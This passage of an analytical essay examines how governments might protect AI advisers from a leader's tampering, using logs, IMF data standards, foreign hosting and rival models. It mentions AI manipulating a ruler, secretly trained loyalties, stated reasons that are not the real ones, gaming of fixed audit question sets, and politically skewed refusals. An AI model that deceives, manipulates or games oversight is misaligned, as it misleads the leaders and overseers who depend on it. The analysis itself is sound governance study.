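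Other changes in Grok's answers did not come from any known instruction. After xAI withdrew the February line, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer than before. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspects that the company had adjusted the model in some other way, such as further training, though it has no direct evidence. In July, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so should find out what its maker thought. xAI then added a line telling it not to. A log of the instructions Grok had before that fix would have contained nothing suspicious.

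xAI disclosed more than some of its competitors did. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published nothing about the standing instructions of their leading systems. Outsiders also caught Grok quickly because millions of people could see its replies and the errors were grotesque. An adviser to a head of government has a handful of users, and a competent aide would move the chance of victory from 20 percent to 35 without mentioning South Africa to anyone who asked about baseball. The log would have to do the work that Grok's public did.

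### What a faultless log would miss

Even if every entry is complete, every witness is honest and every answer carries an attestation, the log cannot show whether the model was already biased when it arrived. The log does identify exactly which model gave the advice, so an inspector could test that model years later, but only if somebody has kept its weights. A government should therefore store a copy of each model it uses, though the supplier of a closed model may refuse to allow this.

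A leader can also take his question to another system. The log might then contain nothing about a war in the month before it began. An investigator would find that odd, but the leader could say he had relied on his generals.

When a leader consults the protected adviser, the log can prove, for example, that on 3 March the adviser estimated a one in five chance of victory. It can't prove that the leader read the estimate or show why he ignored it.

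A tamper-evident log cannot detect data that were false when they were entered. If five frightened offices have inflated a harvest report, the adviser's log will record the hash of the inflated figure. The entry helps only afterwards, when an investigator can use it to see which office supplied the figure and when, and then compare the figure with the village's own books.

In the inequality V + pC ≥ G, a good log brings p close to 1 for any change to the configuration, even one that the leader's own technicians make secretly, but it does not increase C. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers automatically reject unlogged ones. Ministers could likewise refuse to read any paper without proof of logging, but if they owe their posts to the leader, he can order them to read it anyway.

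## Foreign-hosted models and international data standards

If every minister, judge and custodian in a country owes their post to the leader, the penalty for tampering, C, has to come from abroad. An external anchor is a source of advice, data or judgement outside the leader's jurisdiction. The leader cannot dismiss the people who run it, but can usually stop dealing with them. Argentina's government could fine the economists in Buenos Aires who measured inflation, but not the IMF, which eventually censured the government.

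A ruler with no domestic superior might accept such an arrangement because outsiders have things he wants. Lenders can charge him more or refuse to lend, international bodies can withhold recognition, and foreign companies and governments can cut off access to markets or technology. His domestic promises have little credibility because he can revoke them, but a promise that outsiders would penalize him for breaking may persuade people whose money he needs.

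### What subscribers to the IMF's data standard promise

The IMF opened its Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in 1996, after Mexico's financial crisis had shown how little investors knew about some governments' finances. Subscription is voluntary, but the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), which contains the legal text as amended up to 2022, requires subscribers to publish a fixed set of figures on a fixed schedule. For example, they must publish consumer prices and total foreign reserves every month, prices within a month of the end of the month covered and reserves within a week.

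Other promises limit what officials can do around a release. A subscriber must:

- publish a calendar of release dates in advance and give everyone the figures at the same time
- disclose which parts of the government see the figures early
- identify any ministerial commentary that accompanies them
- give notice of major changes in method.

Each subscriber keeps a web page in a standard format, so IMF staff can automatically record when each figure appeared and what period it covers. Once a year the subscriber must also certify that its published descriptions of its methods are accurate, and the staff publish a report on how well each country has complied. If a country stops publishing a monthly figure, the procedure takes about two years:

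| Months since the first notice | What happens if the problem continues |
|---|---|
| 0 | IMF staff notify the country's coordinator and begin technical discussions |
| 3 | Staff open the formal procedure |
| 6 | Staff ask the country's representative on the IMF's board for help |
| 9 | The IMF's managing director writes to the country's governor at the Fund |
| Up to 12 | The IMF posts a public note describing the breach |
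| 24 | The board considers removing the country |

Staff may suspend this procedure for up to three years in a war or disaster, and a subscriber can leave at any time by sending a notice.

The monitoring software can detect a late figure but not a false one, and the legal text makes subscribers responsible for accuracy. Argentina subscribed in 1996 and Greece in 2002, and both published false statistics while they were subscribers. The IMF censured Argentina for breaching a separate treaty duty to supply accurate data. In the inequality V + pC ≥ G, the standard brings p, the chance of discovery, close to 1 for a missing number. It raises p only a little for an invented number, by requiring subscribers to publish enough detail for outsiders to compare related series.

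### Whether subscription pays

The standard seems to get more data published. The IMF (2022) reported that since 2015, 68 countries in its least demanding tier had started publishing key data and 19 SDDS subscribers had moved up to the strictest tier, bringing that tier's total to 27. These counts do not show whether the published data were accurate.

Investors appear to charge SDDS subscribers less interest. Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, found that spreads on new government bonds in dollars, yen and euros fell by nearly 20 percent on average, or about 0.55 percentage points, after a country subscribed. The spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a safe borrower. *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (2006) covered 26 countries and estimated a discount of about 0.5 points for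 the SDDS and 0.2 for the lower tier. For a government that borrows $2 billion, half a point saves $10 million a year.

Both estimates come from IMF publications, and a government that subscribes may also be putting its finances in order, which would lower its borrowing costs anyway. In *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, Moretti (2012) found that publishing the IMF's regular staff reports made almost no difference to spreads in 18 emerging economies, while publishing its assessments of whether they met international standards lowered spreads by nearly 0.3 points between 1999 and 2007. Investors may care more about whether an outsider has checked what a government publishes than about how much it publishes.

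### Borrowing a currency or a court

A currency board is a stricter anchor. The law fixes the exchange rate against a foreign currency, such as the dollar, and requires the issuer to hold enough foreign currency to buy back the money it has issued. With $5 billion in reserves and a one-to-one rate, it can issue 5 billion pesos. A president who orders another billion risks a run, because the reserves can no longer cover everyone who wants dollars. Hong Kong has had a currency board since 1983, and Bulgaria had one from 1997 until it adopted the euro in 2026. Under the Dayton peace agreement, the IMF chose the first governor of Bosnia's central bank, who could not be a citizen of Bosnia or a neighbouring state.

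Anyone holding the local currency can test a currency board by asking to exchange it, but a determined government can still abandon the system. Argentina adopted a version in 1991 that let government bonds count towards part of the backing. Under it, the country had to accept American interest rates when its own economy needed lower ones. Argentina abandoned the system in January 2002, and the peso lost more than two-thirds of its dollar value within months.

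Some rulers have brought in foreign judges. Dubai and Abu Dhabi created financial centres with English-language commercial courts, staffed largely by judges from countries such as England and Australia. Kazakhstan amended its constitution in 2017 to allow a similar centre in Astana. The first chief justice of its court was Harry Woolf, formerly the most senior judge in England and Wales. Investors trust these judges because their reputations and pensions are outside the host country. A foreign judge who resigns can also speak freely at home. After leaving Hong Kong's highest court in 2024, the British judge Jonathan Sumption wrote that the rule of law there was profoundly compromised.

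But the ruler appoints the judges in these financial centres and decides which cases they hear. In 2016 Dubai set up a committee to decide whether disputes belonged in the foreign-staffed courts or the ordinary ones, and in its early years it mostly chose the ordinary ones. Astana's court does not hear criminal or administrative cases, so a minister could not ask it to review the president's interference with an AI adviser.

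A government could use a contract to give such a court jurisdiction over disputes about the adviser. If it promised a hosting company not to change the adviser's instructions without notice, breaking that promise would create a commercial dispute. But the company would have to sue its own customer, and probably would not. The contract should let someone else sue, such as a foreign lender who relies on the adviser's forecasts.

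### Hosting the adviser abroad

Foreign hosting alone does not protect an AI adviser from the ruler, because companies that sell access to language models usually let customers write the standing instructions. To provide that protection, the host would have to control the configuration and either refuse the ruler's changes or accept them only after telling every minister.

The arrangement could borrow the currency board's test by letting any minister query the foreign system directly. A minister who read in a cabinet paper that the system forecast 4 percent growth could check by asking it. If it forecast 1 percent from the same data, he would know that someone had altered the paper. This protects the system's configuration and the way its advice reaches readers, but the ruler's own officials would still supply most of the data.

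The ruler can also cancel the contract. Leaving a currency board can wipe out savings within weeks, but switching software harms nobody immediately, so C is low. The contract could raise C by requiring six months' notice and letting the host publish the date the government left. A ruler who expects trouble would probably keep paying for the foreign adviser but stop asking it anything important.

### When the host cuts off access

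On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the order did not demand a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Its other models kept working. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

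A government that relied on Fable 5 for its budget forecasts would have lost access to it for almost three weeks, through no fault of its own. The threat of losing access deters a ruler from tampering only if the host uses it to punish tampering. A risk of losing access however he behaves does not deter him, and it makes the honest advice, V, worth less to him.

The restrictions may return, because the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. The article quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which has given an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet. Sharaf wants trusted partners to take part in setting controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration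 had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models. ChinaTechNews' repost, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's denial that the administration approves releases.

### Who else reads the question

A ruler who asks a foreign-hosted model whether his army could hold a border for a month reveals to the company hosting it what he is considering. The company can usually read the text it processes, and its government may be able to demand a copy. Processors designed to hide data from their operator would make the text harder to read, but they would offer less protection against a state that controls the data centre.

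The host's government might also want to mislead the ruler. It could have the company slightly change the model's instructions for this one customer, for example so that it understates the strength of an ally's army. The ruler could ask for proof of the configuration, but checking it would require specialists and equipment that he may not have.

A foreign host suits questions that a government could ask in public, such as how fast the economy will grow or what a railway will cost. A sensible leader would not share war plans with it, so it offers little protection on the questions where false advice could do the most harm.

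### Chinese models and forbidden subjects

Foreign models carry their own slants, and China's is unusually visible because its rules require companies to uphold "core socialist values" in generative AI. Companies must also complete a security assessment before offering some services to the public. CEIAS, a research institute, counts 611 AI services and 306 apps that had completed mandatory registration by November 2025.

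Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while the five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

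The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that weaker technology does not explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models researchers compare, so they used requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused requests about China substantially more often than requests about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to help organise peaceful pro-government rallies more often than requests that only expressed an opinion.

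This may matter less to rulers outside China than the refusal rates suggest. A Chinese model might give a ruler frank advice about his own economy and be unreliable only on subjects that involve China, such as a loan from a Chinese bank. But a country deeply in debt to China would need frank advice about those loans.

### When a foreign model repeats the ruler's own propaganda

A foreign model may also have learned from the ruler's own state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train models, shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, and there were about 41 times as many of them as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among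 documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the copies.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. They could not run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in two languages. When GPT-3.5 was asked the same question about China in both languages, human raters judged its answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 percent, as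 expected by chance.

They then examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the sample leaves out languages spread over many countries, such as Arabic. The commercial models were from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Messing has since found that newer ones complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates.

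A ruler who asks a foreign model in his own language how people regard him may therefore get an answer that repeats his own newspapers without naming them as the source. Also asking in English would help reveal this, and a cabinet paper could print both answers where they differ.

American models are also more cautious about criticising repressive governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent about countries that do not. The Board used few prompts and could not identify the cause of the difference. An AI adviser rarely has to write a protest flyer, but a minister might well ask it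 for the strongest case against the president's plan.

### Asking several models at once

A government could put the same question to models from several jurisdictions and show its ministers all the answers. Suppose an American, a Chinese and a French model estimate the chance that a dock strike will last a month at 20, 25 and 60 percent. The briefing should list the three estimates instead of averaging them, as it should with conflicting inflation figures. It should also explain the assumptions behind each estimate, since the French one may be higher because it accounts for the union's large strike fund. The briefing should list any refusal too, because a refusal may mean the subject is sensitive where that model was built.

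The benefit of consulting several models depends on how independent their errors are. If each of three models has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a question in the ruler's favour, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so is about 10 percent. If all three make the same error because they learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the chance stays at 20 percent, and their agreement makes the falsehood more convincing. Models from rival states are less likely to share a government's taboos, but they may all have been trained on the ruler's state media.

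*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) shows that the choice of language also matters. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer very often in Russian, while the American models Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some refusals occurred only because a model lacked information about the person in question.

Whoever picks the models can also influence the result, for example by replacing a model that gives pessimistic answers with two that give optimistic ones. The government should fix the list of models, the languages and the exact wording of the questions in advance. Even then, someone on the ruler's staff will probably assemble the answers, so at least one minister needs to be able to send the questions to the models directly.

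### What sovereign AI gives up

Many governments now fund sovereign AI, meaning models and data centres they control, so that no foreign power can switch them off. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, an Indian opinion article, cited the June order as evidence that the United States now treats models themselves as strategic assets. A Cohere executive quoted in Ya Libnan summarised how governments now think about American technology as "We'll build around what we can't."

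A ruler who owns the data centre need not fear being cut off by a foreign host, but he can change the AI adviser's instructions whenever he likes. Foreign hosting insulates the adviser from him only because the host can refuse his requests.

An open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, offers a compromise. The government could run it at home while a foreign university ran an identical copy with the same published instructions. No host could cut the government off, and outsiders could ask the university's copy any unclassified question and compare its answer with the published advice. The ruler could still alter his own copy, but he would have to explain why the two disagreed. Both copies would still have the model's original slant. Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China even in open-weight Chinese models, so downloading a model may import its developer's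 restrictions.

### Small debtors and great powers

External anchors work best in a state that needs something from outsiders every year. A small government that lives on loans and aid can lose its next payment if lenders stop trusting its figures. The Namibia Economist's *Namibia joins the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard* reports that Namibia recently became the fifth country in sub-Saharan Africa to subscribe to the SDDS. Lenders could also ask such a government to host its AI budget adviser abroad or to publish several models' answers. But lenders care about deficits and reserves, and may never ask whether the president hears the truth about his army or his popularity. Some lenders would also overlook a breach in return for a military base.

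A state's wealth matters as well as its size. The United Arab Emirates is small but doesn't depend on aid, and it accepted foreign judges to attract investors. Its ruler can therefore choose which outsiders to satisfy and on what subjects. Membership of a bloc such as the European Union can constrain a government more than debt does. Hungary's government abolished its fiscal council but backed down over its central bank when the European Central Bank objected.

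A great power has much less to lose. Russia subscribed to the SDDS in 2005. Subscription is voluntary, but subscribers commit to observing the standard, according to Scoop's notice *Russian Federation Subscribes to the IMF's SDDS*. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures. Sanctions had already cut its government off from most Western lenders, so the threat of higher borrowing costs had little force when the government had most reason to hide its figures.

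Great powers can also build their own models. An American president does not need to rent one from abroad, and the companies that make the strongest models are subject to his government's orders, as Anthropic learned in June. Foreign researchers could still use models he does not control to check his advisers' public claims and publish the answers, though he would be free to ignore them.

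## When the protected adviser becomes a power of its own

The strongest case against insulating an AI adviser is that the leader might lose the control he has when he can ignore all his advisers. If he cannot correct the adviser and cannot work without it, the adviser in effect governs without being accountable to anyone.

The argument has four premises:

- **Dependence.** The leader cannot do his job without the adviser.
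- **Superior information.** The adviser draws on far more material than he can read, so he cannot tell when it is wrong.
- **No appeal.** Nobody can change an answer that looks mistaken.
- **No removal.** Nobody can replace the adviser.

A capable system could create dependence and a gap in knowledge between itself and the leader even without legal protection. Insulation would then rule out appeal and removal. This objection is strongest against a good adviser, because a leader would soon stop consulting a bad one.

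### Emperors who signed what others drafted

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws the argument from the history of imperial China. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, which tends to pass to whoever handles the information. Emperors kept the right to decide, while the people who ran their paperwork gained much of the capacity to govern.

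In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chancellor so that he alone would hold executive power. No emperor could read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each report on a slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. Approving it took one brushstroke, but rejecting it meant working through the case from the beginning. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. A busy prime minister faces the same choice when an AI system drafts a decision paper.

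After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to move faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and this gave them power. Niu points out that if a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine had no influence on his decision. Many AI systems make a similar selection when they search a ministry's files. The software gives the model only the few documents it rates most relevant, and the reader never learns what it left out.

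Niu's oldest case is Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, who presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and the others learned to agree with him. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for pleasing its raters. But Zhao Gao was testing the officials, not the emperor's source of information. A closer modern parallel would be an aide who circulates a plainly false AI forecast to see which ministers repeat it.

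None of these intermediaries had legal protection from the emperor, who could dismiss a secretary or execute a eunuch. They gained power anyway because he needed somebody to handle the paperwork. The best reply to the claim that insulation creates the danger is that an unprotected adviser can make a leader just as dependent. But the power to dismiss mattered. In 1627 a new Ming emperor removed Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch who had dominated the previous reign, within months of taking the throne, which would have been harder if a law had protected Wei.

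Niu also looks for signs of the problem in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a database of AI failures publicized by journalists and others. A 0.1 rise in a country's score for online public services, on a United Nations index from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. A second method's estimate is significant at the usual 5 percent level but relies on six countries.

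Niu accepts that the data fit two explanations. Governments with better digital services may make fewer mistakes, or they may handle complaints in ways that keep mistakes out of the news. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded repayments that many welfare recipients did not owe, harmed people for years before a royal commission investigated it. A leader who never hears a complaint about his adviser therefore cannot conclude that it is working well.

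### A president who cannot do better

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar fear at a banking conference in July 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). He worried that models might "accidentally take over the world" because people come to rely on systems they do not understand. He asked what would happen if a president could not do better than follow a future ChatGPT's recommendation but could not understand it. Following it might be right each time, he said, but society would have handed over a large part of its decision-making.

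Altman draws a comparison with chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov, a person choosing among a computer's suggested moves could for a while beat either a person or a computer playing alone. Then the computers improved until the person only made them worse. This took much longer than the two or three months Altman gives, since teams of people and computers were still beating strong chess machines in 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat. But few people now doubt that a human partner has little to add.

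The comparison with chess is weaker for politics, where people often disagree about what counts as winning. Suppose an adviser correctly forecasts that a new railway will raise national income by 0.3 percent and force 4,000 families to move. The forecast doesn't settle whether to build the railway. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that choices between competing values need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply, however capable. A president could therefore defer to the adviser on the forecast and still decide whether to build, provided the briefing shows him the choice. If it only recommends building, it might not mention the families.

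The leader would still have to trust the forecast. Legislatures and courts face the same problem whenever they supervise experts. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that American law sharply limits government agencies even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts. A judge who knows no chemistry can still ask whether an agency considered the evidence, answered objections and kept to its task. A leader could ask the same of an AI adviser, but the adviser's written reasons may not be its real ones, as one of So and Imas's trials suggested.

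A small test shows how easily a leader can ignore an AI adviser and how the adviser might still influence him. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the researcher Alex de Waal asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have written before the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, using only material that was public by 26 February 2026. In about four minutes, Claude produced a memo that put the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10 to 15 percent and the chance of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 percent. This does not prove foresight, because de Waal wrote his request after the attack and mentioned killing Iran's supreme leader in it.

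Nobody in the White House had to read such a memo, and de Waal doesn't know what advice Trump received or whether he paid attention to it. But the passage de Waal quotes from the memo's ending lists alternatives to war, including covert sabotage, sanctions and security guarantees for Israel, and omits negotiation. A president who relied on that list would have chosen freely, but only among options that someone or something else had selected.

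### Swaying one person

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators have the most to fear from AI. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas to take over an authoritarian state it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual". He adds that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from revolutions, and that a ruler who gives AI too much power may become its puppet.

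Threats would not help an autocrat control an AI adviser. "You can't send an AI to the gulag," as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it. The autocrat can switch the system off instead, but a strict insulation rule could take that option away, so Harari's argument counts against insulation in an autocracy in particular.

Harari's scenario assumes a system with aims of its own, and there is no public evidence that any government's AI adviser has them. But a person could use even an adviser without aims to manipulate the ruler, and leaving it unprotected would make that easier. An aide who could rewrite its instructions overnight might have it gradually build a false case that a loyal general was plotting, and a paranoid ruler might believe it.

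The number of people an AI would have to sway also depends partly on design. If a whole ruling council receives each estimate, persuading the ruler alone is not enough. Democracies may be less safe than Harari suggests. If congressional staff, judges' clerks and reporters all get their summaries from the same two or three models, the institutions he expects to resist may make the same mistake as the president.

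### Which powers may go to people nobody elected

Democracies already give power to officials whom voters cannot remove, and the theory of when they should do so is useful for judging a protected adviser. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that an independent agency should get a task only if the public broadly agrees on the task's purpose, politicians would struggle to keep a promise to pursue that purpose themselves, and the task involves no big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. He also argues that the legislature should set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor.

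An AI adviser with a mandate to be accurate meets most of these conditions. Hardly anyone openly wants false forecasts, and a promise not to tamper with them is as hard to keep as a promise of low inflation. Whether the adviser meets the condition about values depends on its task. It can meet the condition while estimating that a tax cut would cost 8 billion, but not while recommending the cut. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because deciding whose losses to estimate is also a choice about values.

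Tucker doesn't think expertise alone justifies independence. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. A protected adviser would do exactly that, so by this reasoning his objection doesn't apply to it. But the Ming secretaries also only advised. A protected adviser avoids the objection only if the leader can refuse its advice in practice, which the law cannot guarantee.

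A government could check whether its AI adviser has gained power of its own by counting how often the leader changes or rejects its proposals. If he accepts all 400 drafts, either the drafts are excellent or he has stopped deciding, and the count cannot show which. A better test would be to switch the adviser off for one week every few months and have the cabinet prepare its decisions without it. The papers would take longer and probably be worse. If the ministers could not produce them at all, the leader would know that he could no longer refuse the adviser's help.

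Tucker also asks for restraint from officials who have secure jobs. A general may argue with a president repeatedly because the president can dismiss him, but Tucker thinks central bankers, who are harder to remove, "must not press and press". They should say plainly what they think and keep to matters within their mandate. An AI adviser could press harder than any official, since it can be with the leader all day. A sensible rule might have it warn the leader once that the evidence contradicts his plan, and again only when the evidence changes. The drawback is that a leader who hastily dismissed a good warning might not hear it again.

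### Three possible holders of the power

If a protected adviser becomes a power of its own, that power could belong to the system, to the custodians who control its configuration, or to the developer that trained it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders get information, they can debate it with those responsible, and somebody can pass a judgement that has consequences. Applying these conditions gives different results for each possible holder.

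| Holder | Information | Debate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Inspectors can question copies of it | It can give reasons, but perhaps not the real ones | A penalty means nothing to it, so people have to bear the penalty |
| The custodians | A log shows what they changed | A committee can summon them | Whoever has the authority can dismiss them |
| The developer | Outsiders see what it discloses or what a contract requires | Its staff can testify, at least in their own country | A government can cancel the contract if it has an alternative |

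The custodians probably deserve the most attention at present. A custodian can change what the cabinet believes by deciding that the older intelligence database is unreliable, or by delaying a new model until after the budget. Insulation would give custodians long terms and protection from dismissal, making them the kind of unelected officials who worry Tucker. But the problem is familiar, and the remedies that work on central bankers should also work on custodians.

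The developer is harder to hold to account. It may have trained a secret loyalty into the model, but it has power even if it hasn't. If fifty governments use one company's model and that model tends to underestimate strikes or droughts, all fifty are affected, and most of their citizens have no say over the company. Protecting the adviser from the leader doesn't solve this problem, and a badly written law for such protection could make it worse by stopping the government from changing supplier.

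### Remedies that also let pressure in

Any remedy for an unaccountable adviser gives somebody a way to correct it, and a leader may be able to use that power to bend the adviser instead. Peterson (2026) makes a version of this argument with a formal model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. Governments make AI manageable by judging its output against stable criteria and repeatable checks. After a change of government, new office-holders can study those checks from the inside and learn what the checks will let them do. Suppose an inspector tests the adviser for flattery with the same hundred questions each month. A new chief of staff who obtains the list could write an instruction that slants the adviser's answers to every question except those hundred.

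A narrow mandate would limit the adviser to estimates on named subjects. The leader could no longer get recommendations from it and might turn to a consumer chatbot for them, without oversight. He could also use the mandate against the adviser, for example by declaring that it doesn't cover army casualties.

Giving reasons with every answer would let readers find mistakes. Niu also wants the system to record the documents it found but did not use, with a code for each exclusion, such as "duplicate" or "too old". A reviewer could then notice if it regularly drops reports from one ministry. These records would be long, and few people would read them. They would also show the leader's staff which documents change an estimate, and so which ones to withhold next time.

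Niu would add delays before major decisions, so that whoever approves a draft must first ask for more evidence or write down why they agree. This deliberately gives up some of the speed that governments buy these systems for, and it may be too slow in a military crisis.

Fixed terms would give the government regular chances to replace the adviser. Custodians could serve a single term of six or seven years, and the government could hold an open competition between models every two years. Because the leader could not choose when to replace an adviser, he would find it harder to punish one unwelcome forecast. But he could wait for a term to end and then install a more agreeable adviser, so another body should have a say in the appointment. He would also lose good models along with bad ones.

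**Rival advisers** would give the leader a way to challenge the advice of either one. Niu proposes pairing each important draft with a written critique and recording how the disagreement was settled. The Ming emperors had a cruder version, in which the eunuchs who handled the red ink counterbalanced the secretaries who wrote the drafts. Some of those eunuchs, including Wei Zhongxian, became more dangerous than the secretaries. A leader with two advisers may also quote only the one that agrees with him, though putting both answers in the same cabinet paper would help.

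The most important way around an adviser's protection is to change the law that grants it. The magazine Inside Story quotes Tucker's view that rules for independent bodies should normally be "laid down in ordinary legislation" after national debate, which means that a later majority can change them. Voters need that power in case a protected body does its job badly, but Hungary's parliament used the same power to dismantle its fiscal council. A law cannot let parliament correct a bad adviser and also stop it from punishing an honest one, because both take the same vote.

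### Overruling the adviser in public

One exception to insulation lets the leader reject the adviser's conclusion if he does so openly and gives reasons, much as a British chancellor may depart from the official forecast. This comes close to preserving accountability without helping a leader who wants to tamper with the advice, because he makes the final decision and answers to voters for it, while the adviser's estimate stays unchanged.

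The leader's right to overrule the adviser can increase the adviser's power if the leader is afraid to use it. Niu observes that an official who overrides a machine and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. Suppose a president thinks the adviser's plan has a 40 percent chance of failing and his own plan 30 percent. If he would lose 5 from a failure after following the adviser and 10 from a failure after overruling it, his expected losses are 2 and 3, so he follows the plan he thinks is more likely to fail. If he would lose 10 in both cases, his expected losses are 4 and 3, and he follows his own plan.

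Leaders face more blame for mistakes they make by overruling the adviser than for mistakes they make by following it, and a public record of every overrule increases the difference. The government could reduce this imbalance by also requiring written reasons when the leader follows the adviser, and by refusing to accept "the system recommended it" as a reason. This would add paperwork, and an aide might ask the adviser to write the reasons.

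A public overrule also does not remove all pressure. A president who rejects the adviser ten times in a year and mocks it each time puts pressure on its custodians, especially if he influences their budget. But they could cite their own record in response.

Other openings could work similarly if they let the leader add material but not remove it. He could attach a dissent, submit a new source or request a second model's answer, while the original estimate stayed in the paper. Changes to the adviser's general instructions could take effect after three months and apply to every question, so he could fix a real fault but not change the forecast he is currently considering. However, too much added material can hide an estimate as effectively as deleting it.

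A delay is dangerous if the adviser malfunctions badly. Tucker wants independent agencies to settle in advance what will happen in an emergency, such as a temporary extension of their powers approved by elected politicians. An adviser's rules could similarly let the leader suspend it at once, provided he announces the suspension. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the cabinet or parliament renewed it. He could abuse this by suspending the adviser the week before an invasion. His ministers would then have no forecast from it, but they would know it was missing, whereas they might not notice if he had rewritten one.
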